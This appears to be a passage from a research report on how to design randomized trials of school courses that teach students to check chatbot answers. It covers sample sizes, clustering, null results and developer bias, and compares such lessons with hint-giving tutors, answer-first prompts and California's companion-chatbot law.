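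Billot et al. (2024) write that the analysis of every such trial must account for this similarity. A researcher who ignored it here would underestimate the uncertainty by almost half. A course with no effect would then have about a 29% chance of producing a "significant" result, instead of 5%.

### How many classes a trial needs

A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs 16/*d*² students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The rule assumes that students' outcomes are independent, so a trial that assigns whole classes must also apply the multiplier.

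| Effect to detect (*d*) | Independent students per group | Students per group after multiplying by 3.4 | Classes of 25 per group | Classes per group if first-test scores explain 30% of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,360 | 55 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 5,440 | 218 | 153 |
| 0.06 | 4,444 | 15,111 | 605 | 424 |

The last column shows the value of testing students before the course. Some students are already good at spotting errors, and researchers can subtract the part of each later score that the first test predicts, which leaves less unexplained variation to obscure the effect of the course. If the first test explains 30% of the variation both between and within classes, the trial needs 30% fewer classes. Brenøe and Thieme also assume 30% in their Swiss trial of an AI workshop, along with an ICC of 0.05, and plan for 74 schools with about 30 students each. They calculate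 that the trial can detect an effect of 0.156, and the rule of thumb gives 0.157.

The ICC matters as much as the first test, and it varies with the outcome measured. Parker and colleagues found that most ICCs were below 0.04 when pupils described their own feelings and behavior, but reached 0.2 within classrooms when teachers rated pupils, partly because one teacher often rates the whole class. Detecting an effect of 0.2 without using a first test takes 32 classes per group at an ICC of 0.04 and 93 at an ICC of 0.2. *Intraclass correlation values for adolescent health outcomes in secondary schools* (Shackleton, Hale and colleagues, 2016) cites school-level ICCs of 0.10 to 0.25 for academic achievement in the UK. A test of discernment is probably more like an academic test than a questionnaire about feelings, so an ICC of 0.10 may be optimistic.

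The problem is worse when a trial assigns and tests whole schools. The plan for *The Sources of Strength Australia Project* assumed an ICC of only 0.04, but with 300 students per school the multiplier was 12.96, so each school counted as about 23 unrelated students. Testing one or two classes in each of many schools is a better use of money than testing everyone in a few.

Even so, assigning classes within a school doesn't always allow a smaller trial. In the Chilean experiment, about a third of the comparison students saw the emails meant for the others. If a third of the comparison students learned everything in the AI course, an effect of 0.2 would look like 0.13, and the trial would need 123 classes per group instead of 55.

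*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the number of classes needed from 55 to 93. The document allows a looser standard for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, a size that 55 classes of 25 would meet. The usual 5% seems reasonable for this course, provided another team repeats the trial before the course becomes compulsory.

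### What a null result can rule out

If a trial has 10 classes per group and finds no difference at all, its 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.3 to 0.3. That range includes the benefit that the Indian course still had after four months, and a harm of the same size. The trial can rule out only effects larger than about 0.3 in either direction. With 55 classes per group, the interval narrows to about −0.14 to 0.14, which rules out the effect of 0.2 that the trial was designed to detect, but not an effect of 0.1.

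Trials with thousands of students often end without a clear answer too. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 trials from one British and one American funder that publish every result. The trials involved more than 1.2 million students. The average effect on academic outcomes was 0.06 standard deviations, but the average trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.21 or more. In 40% of the trials, the data did not clearly show whether the program worked.

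Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* explains that an effect size of 0.06 means a random student from the program would outscore a random student from the comparison group 51.7% of the time. A trial with 55 classes per group would have only about a 13% chance of detecting this effect.

The AI course might do better than 0.06, because many of those trials used general exams that had little to do with what the program taught. An effect is easier to show when a course on checking AI answers is followed by a test of that skill. But D.A.R.E.'s average effect on drug use was no more than 0.06, so the districts should not count on an effect of 0.2 on what students do at home.

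A school with six classes can't run a conclusive trial alone, but its results can be combined with those from other schools. If 11 districts each assign five classes to the course and five to the comparison, and all use the same test on the same schedule, together they have 55 classes in each group.

### Problems that AI adds

#### The chatbot changes during the trial

School trials take months, and AI companies release new models faster than that. METR (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

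Existing models can also change during a trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of 16 researchers who had run trials with AI, one of whom noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse many more requests. If a change reaches both groups in a trial at the same time, the comparison stays fair, but the result applies to a course taught while the chatbots were changing. If it reaches only one group, perhaps because that group's schools pay for a different subscription, researchers can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the software.

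The districts should therefore give both groups the same accounts, test them in the same week, and record the model and date of every test. Where possible, they should pay for access to a fixed version of the model. Some of the French pupils had to switch chatbots when their usual one failed, so Clerc and colleagues checked that the weak prompts produced poor answers on every model the pupils used. The districts could run the same check before each round of testing.

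#### The comparison group learns anyway

A friend, a video, or a chatbot that starts adding links and warnings can teach students in a comparison class to check AI answers. The gap between the groups may then shrink even if students in the course learn as much as before. The smaller gap is still useful to measure, because a course that adds nothing to what students pick up elsewhere isn't worth six lessons.

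The researchers still need to know why the gap shrank. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested holding an "amnesty" after the last test, when participants can admit without penalty that they used something they weren't supposed to, and then excluding those participants' data. In a school trial, excluding data this way would remove the most curious students only from the comparison group, so the main analysis should keep them. Their answers can instead help estimate how much of the course reached that group.

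#### The test goes stale

A test that uses saved chatbot answers will still contain mistakes for students to find as chatbots improve. But students may remember the answers, and an answer that was right in September, such as who holds a public office, can be wrong by May. The researchers could use some saved answers in every round and replace the rest with recent ones, checking all of them just before each test. They should judge the course by comparing the groups' scores on the same day, since a change from one round to the next may come from the questions rather than the course.

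### Why good results shrink

A small trial that finds a significant effect has usually overestimated it. With 10 classes per group, the measured effect must exceed about 0.32 to be significant. If the course's true effect is 0.1, the trial will either miss it or overestimate it at least threefold. When developers publish mainly their successes, buyers see mostly exaggerated results.

A further problem is that studies report substantially larger effects, on average, when a program's developer carried out or commissioned them. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found this in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, using the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's archive of research on school programs. The abstract, reprinted in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), adds that the difference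 did not arise simply because developers evaluated more effective programs.

The Hechinger Report covered an earlier version of the research, based on roughly 170 studies in reading and math, and reported that insiders' studies found 70% more benefit than independent studies did. If that average applied to AI courses, a developer's effect of 0.2 would correspond to about 0.12 in an independent trial, which would need 152 classes per group to detect. Nobody knows whether it applies, but 0.12 is a better planning assumption than the developer's own figure.

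Effects also seem to be smaller when developers are less involved. Among the British trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis examined, those run in ideal conditions had an average effect of 0.05, and those run in more ordinary conditions, with less oversight from the developer, averaged 0.01. The two kinds of trial mostly tested different programs, so the gap doesn't show how much any one program's effect would fall. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also suggest that some programs are based on unreliable research, and that funders could require that research to be repeated before paying for a large trial. This is sensible because a large trial costs about £500,000.

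Counting favorable studies does not protect a district from choosing an ineffective curriculum. Straight Talk on Evidence criticizes the What Works Clearinghouse for giving small preliminary studies the same standing as larger, more definitive ones. It argues that the Clearinghouse has therefore rated programs as beneficial when the evidence as a whole showed the opposite. A district with one large independent trial and three small ones from the developer should rely mainly on the large one.

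### Adopting, revising or dropping the course

The districts should agree on what they will do with the results before anyone sees them. For a trial with 55 classes per group, they could use these rules:

- Adopt the course if discernment improves by at least 0.2, the confidence interval excludes zero, and students' acceptance of right answers falls by no more than five percentage points.
- Drop it if acceptance of right answers clearly falls by more than that, or if another listed harm is confirmed.
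- Revise it once and test it again if the interval rules out an improvement of 0.2 but the course did no harm and taught students something.
- Extend the trial if the interval includes both zero and 0.2.

The table applies the rules to three invented courses, with results from four months after the last lesson.

| | Comparison | Course A | Course B | Course C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 81% | 69% | 80% |
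| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 38% | 36% | 49% |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 0.84 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Effect on discernment (*d*, 95% confidence interval) | | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.39) | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Effect on knowledge (*d*) | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Decision | | Adopt | Drop | Revise once |

Course A improved discernment, so the districts should adopt it. They should also tell parents and school boards what the effect means in practice. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting raw results beside standardized ones for this reason. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a student who took Course A would accept 0.6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. At 20 questions a day, that is about one fewer wrong answer every eight days.

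Districts that adopt a curriculum can also test it again as they introduce it. Few can train all their teachers at once, so they could draw lots to decide which schools start this year and which start next year, then test students in both groups. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended using phased rollouts this way. The comparison would show whether the course still works with ordinary teachers and newer chatbots.

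Course B's students accepted the fewest wrong answers, and a developer could truthfully advertise that. But they became more cautious about right answers too. For every 100 answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 10 more right answers and accept 0.7 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is about 15 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is rarely true of homework. The districts should stop teaching the course. If the developer adds practice at confirming right answers, the result is a new course that needs its own trial.

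Course C taught students a good deal about AI but did not change their decisions. The interval rules out the improvement that the districts wanted, so testing the course in more classes would not help. The districts could replace some of the explanation with practice at checking answers, run another pilot and test the new version once. If behavior still doesn't change, they should drop the course and use the time for other subjects. A single lesson on how chatbots work could stay in computer science, where knowledge is the goal.

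## Comparing lessons with changes to AI tools and rules

A district that drops a course can still change the AI tools its students use, or the rules for using them. Such changes also affect students who missed the lesson or forgot it. Some redesigned tools have had clearer effects on wrong answers and copied schoolwork than most AI literacy lessons. However, these effects usually appeared in experiments where people could not easily switch to another tool.

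### The case against relying on lessons

Many students know that chatbots make mistakes and believe that relying on them harms critical thinking, but use them anyway because it saves effort. How much effort it saves depends largely on the tool. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Think Before You Accept* that AI writing assistants typically list many revisions and then ask only whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the suggestions takes a separate decision for each. After six lessons on careful checking, students would still face that design every evening, whereas a better design would help every time they used the tool.

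Drug policy supports this argument up to a point. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996) reports that 29 American states lowered their drinking ages between 1970 and 1975. By 1988, every state had set the age at 21. *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* reports that alcohol-related crashes rose 10% when states lowered the age and fell by an average of 16% among people under 21 when states raised it. People who grew up with the higher age also drank less at 21 to 25, when they could legally buy alcohol.

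The table compares these laws with school programs.

| Measure | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| D.A.R.E. | Drug use | About 7% lower, if 30 of every 100 students would otherwise use drugs |
| School programs that combine several approaches | Marijuana use after a year or more | 17% lower (1% to 31%) |
| British alcohol lessons | Heavy drinking in the past month | About a third lower |
| Drinking age of 21 | Alcohol-related crashes, under 21 | 16% lower |
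| State laws setting the tobacco sale age at 21 | Smoking at ages 18 to 20 | 34% lower (15% to 53%) |

The table can't rank the measures exactly because the outcomes differ. A fall in crashes doesn't show how many teenagers stopped drinking, and *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* concludes that the drinking age has had only a minor effect on teenage drinking.

The tobacco figure from *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* relies on a single study of state laws. *Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined seven estimates for ages 11 to 20 and found one fewer smoker per 100 young people, with a confidence interval ranging from three fewer smokers to slightly more smokers. *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age* (Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues, 2024) rated the evidence as moderate for ages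 18 to 20 but low for ages 11 to 17, which includes most secondary students.

The best lessons have therefore matched the effects of some laws. But a law has the advantage of covering a whole state without requiring thousands of teachers to be trained. Taxes on alcohol and tobacco have the same advantage, but they discourage use by raising prices, and students can use many chatbots for free.

### A chatbot that gives hints instead of answers

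The best test of a redesigned study tool took place in about 50 math classes at a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some classes a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others a version that offered hints but withheld the answer, and a third group only books and notes. Teachers had supplied the hint version with the solution to each problem and students' common mistakes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students heard a review of the topic, practiced, and then took an exam without help.

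*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the effects on scores. The table adds these effects to the comparison group's average scores.

| | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Hint tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| Effect on the exam (*d*) | | −0.19 | −0.01 |

The hint tutor prevented the harm, but students did no better with it than with a textbook. Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

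The plain chatbot got only about half of the practice problems right when the researchers asked it for the answer. But its errors in reasoning did not clearly explain the lower exam scores, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that students used it as a crutch. A more accurate chatbot might therefore do just as much harm, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with correct answers also suggest. It is less clear whether the hint tutor's hints or its teacher-written material mattered, because it differed from the plain chatbot in both.

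Later studies give less reason to think hints are always better. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (March 2026), found 20 strong causal studies of AI in education, none of which tested AI tools for students in American schools. In the November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52, including five that tested such tools in American schools. Overall, AI seemed more useful for explaining material than for producing students' work, but neither use consistently improved learning.

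Among the studies in the update, Cao and colleagues found that 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that started with hints. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave some of 6,997 middle-school students an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed their practice and did not improve their overall scores on a later test. It did improve results on one kind of problem they had practiced when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

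The most encouraging school result came from a randomized trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone. One group used Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons for eight weeks, and the other students had ordinary teaching. The Gemini group's scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher. Its students worked in pairs, teachers set the goals, and the class discussed the work, so the gain may have come from the teaching as much as from the chatbot. Google helped run the trial.

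Schools can change assignments as well as tools. Rismanchian and colleagues, also in the Stanford update, analyzed 3.2 million records from an online math platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on unsupervised problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on graph problems that were harder to enter. On supervised questions, their odds of correctly answering the easily pasted kind fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The study suggests that schools should move some practice into class, where students can't paste questions into a chatbot, though it was not a randomized trial.

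### Making people think before they accept an answer

A tool can prompt people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, or to explain why they accept a suggestion. Researchers call these steps "cognitive forcing". Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the first with student teachers in China, who chose how to respond to classroom situations. Half of the AI advice in that experiment was bad. Tao and colleagues tested the second in a university data science course, where students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed.

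| Experiment | Step | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Discernment (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | See the AI's advice first | 66% | 47% | 0.5 |
| Yan | Answer first | 65% | 26% | 1.0 |
| Tao and colleagues | Accept or reject | 81% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Tao and colleagues | Accept or reject, and write a reason | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |

The *d′* values are calculated from the averages. Unlike the short text about ChatGPT that Puppart and Aru tested, these steps reduced acceptance of bad advice without clearly reducing acceptance of good advice. But students who had to write a reason still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and Tao and colleagues found many of the reasons superficial.

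Answering before seeing the advice would help much less if the chatbot were reliable. Across good and bad advice, Yan's participants chose the experts' answer 59% of the time if they answered first and 52% if they saw the advice first. If 95% of the advice had been good, and people had responded to good and bad advice as they did in the study, both figures would have been about 65%.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found something similar with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In their first experiment, 80 people judged whether two photos showed the same person. When they had to request the AI's advice, they did slightly worse on the pairs the AI had judged correctly, and their overall accuracy did not improve. Schools should therefore save these steps for work where mistakes matter or where forming an answer is part of the learning.

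Other results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the few approaches with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three cognitive forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, and adding "what if" questions did not help further, although participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

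Teachers can also change how they grade. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave people AI advice that was always wrong (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the advice less and admit more often that they did not know. A teacher could give partial credit for "I couldn't confirm this". But because all the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether such grading would also make students reject good advice.

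### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 is one of the more detailed laws on chatbots designed as companions. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Companies must tell minors they are talking to AI, remind them periodically to take a break, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They must also warn users that these chatbots may not suit some minors, according to the California Legislature's analysis of a later bill. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

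These duties do not set an age limit. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual exchanges. A new child-safety bill passed the Assembly on August 31, 2026, and returned to the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). A separate law requires app developers to request a signal about a user's age from the operating system or app store, which could make age rules easier to enforce.

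No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces emotional dependence. A reminder that the chatbot is AI may do little for lonely students who already know that. The design of the chatbot might matter more. Walker and colleagues describe a six-week trial in which an AI well-being app improved college students' resilience and sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness, but had no clear effect on depression or anxiety. The summary includes no measure of dependence, and the app's users were older than most school students.

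### Why tools and rules are not enough

During the Turkish trial, a teacher and another staff member in each class kept students from opening other websites. Nobody supervises students that way at home, so even if a school buys a tutor that gives only hints, a student who wants the answer can get it from a free chatbot on a phone.

A rule can do some good even if it is easy to evade. Toomey and colleagues note that minors could easily get alcohol despite the drinking age, yet crashes fell. Enforcement can also affect whether a rule works. Li and colleagues describe a study in which tobacco laws had no overall effect on teenage smoking, but laws that licensed retailers, set penalties and allowed stricter local rules were associated with less smoking.

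A more serious problem is that users may switch to something worse. After some states restricted flavored e-cigarettes, vaping among young adults in 2022 was 6.7 percentage points below the expected trend, but smoking was 2.7 points above it, according to *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*. A strict age limit on well-known chatbots could similarly push some teenagers toward obscure ones with fewer safeguards.

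Companies may also have little reason to keep a restriction that benefits students. The Stanford review also includes a trial with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, in which a chatbot that taught through questions increased engagement, but students found it less helpful than one that answered directly. A company whose chatbot withholds answers may lose those students to a competitor.

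Lessons could help with some of these problems, because students can use what they learn with any chatbot. They may also make good tools more effective. In one study in the Stanford review, college students who were better at prompting AI and checking its output learned more from ChatGPT, though they may have differed from other students in other ways. Students who understand why a teacher bans AI from a first draft may be more willing to follow the rule, but none of these studies tested that. These are good reasons to combine lessons with other measures, but only if the lessons work.

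### What each option costs

Washington State estimates that Life Skills Training produces about $16 in benefits for every dollar spent, with a 37% chance that the benefits would not exceed the costs. A similar estimate for AI lessons would require putting a dollar value on an essay that a student writes without copying, which nobody has done convincingly.

A school can estimate how much a course costs for each student whose behavior changes. If a course that costs $118 per student, as Life Skills Training does, led five of every 100 students to stop copying from chatbots, the school would spend $2,360 for each student who stopped. At $4.84 per student, the cost of the misinformation course in India, it would spend about $97. The five students are an assumption, since no trial has measured that outcome in schools.

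Changes to tools take time as well as money. If writing a reason takes one minute and a student does it ten times on each of 180 school days, that adds up to 30 hours a year, compared with four and a half hours for six 45-minute lessons. The Turkish hint tutor also required teachers to prepare material for 57 problems, which covered about 15% of one semester's math in three grades. At that rate, covering the whole semester would take about 380 problems. A legal duty on chatbot companies costs schools little, but the state has to pay for enforcement.

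### Which option to use for each behavior

| Behavior | Best-supported option | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers | A combination: answer first or write a reason on important work, plus lessons on checking | Moderate for each part, but no trial of both together |
| Handing over schoolwork | Tool design and school rules: hint tutors in class and regular work without AI | Moderate in supervised classes, weak for homework |
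| Depending emotionally on chatbots | No clear winner; support for lonely students and safety duties are both reasonable | Very weak |
| Making sexual fakes of classmates | No clear winner; restricting the apps and adapting a bullying program are both reasonable | No direct evidence |

To study the problem of wrong AI answers, researchers could randomly assign 112 classes to four equal groups: a course on checking AI's answers, a chatbot that asks for the student's answer first, both, or neither. They could then use all 112 classes to compare the course with no course, and again to compare the special chatbot with an ordinary one. Each comparison would have 56 classes per side, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 under the earlier assumptions. Testing whether the course makes the chatbot more effective, or the reverse, would take about four times as many classes for an effect of the same size.

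The researchers should test every student on an ordinary chatbot as well as the special one. If the special chatbot helps only while students are using it, the school has to keep it in place, whereas a successful course should help students on both. A trial on schoolwork could use the same four groups, with a tutor that gives hints and a lesson on studying with AI. The main outcome would be an exam without AI, taken after weeks in which students could use any chatbot at home.

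Testing ways to limit emotional dependence on chatbots would require a chatbot company's help. With permission from teenagers and their parents, the company could turn on stronger break reminders for a randomly chosen half of the teenagers in the study. Researchers could separately assign half of all the participants to a counselor-led group on making friends, then compare how lonely the teenagers felt and whom they last turned to when upset.

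Fake sexual images are too rare for a small trial to detect a change in how often they occur. Using anonymous surveys, researchers could compare states that restrict the apps that make these images at different times, as researchers did with tobacco laws. Within those states, they could randomly choose which schools add a lesson on the images to an existing bullying program. The surveys would have to start before the restrictions take effect, because students can't reliably report afterward how common the images used to be.
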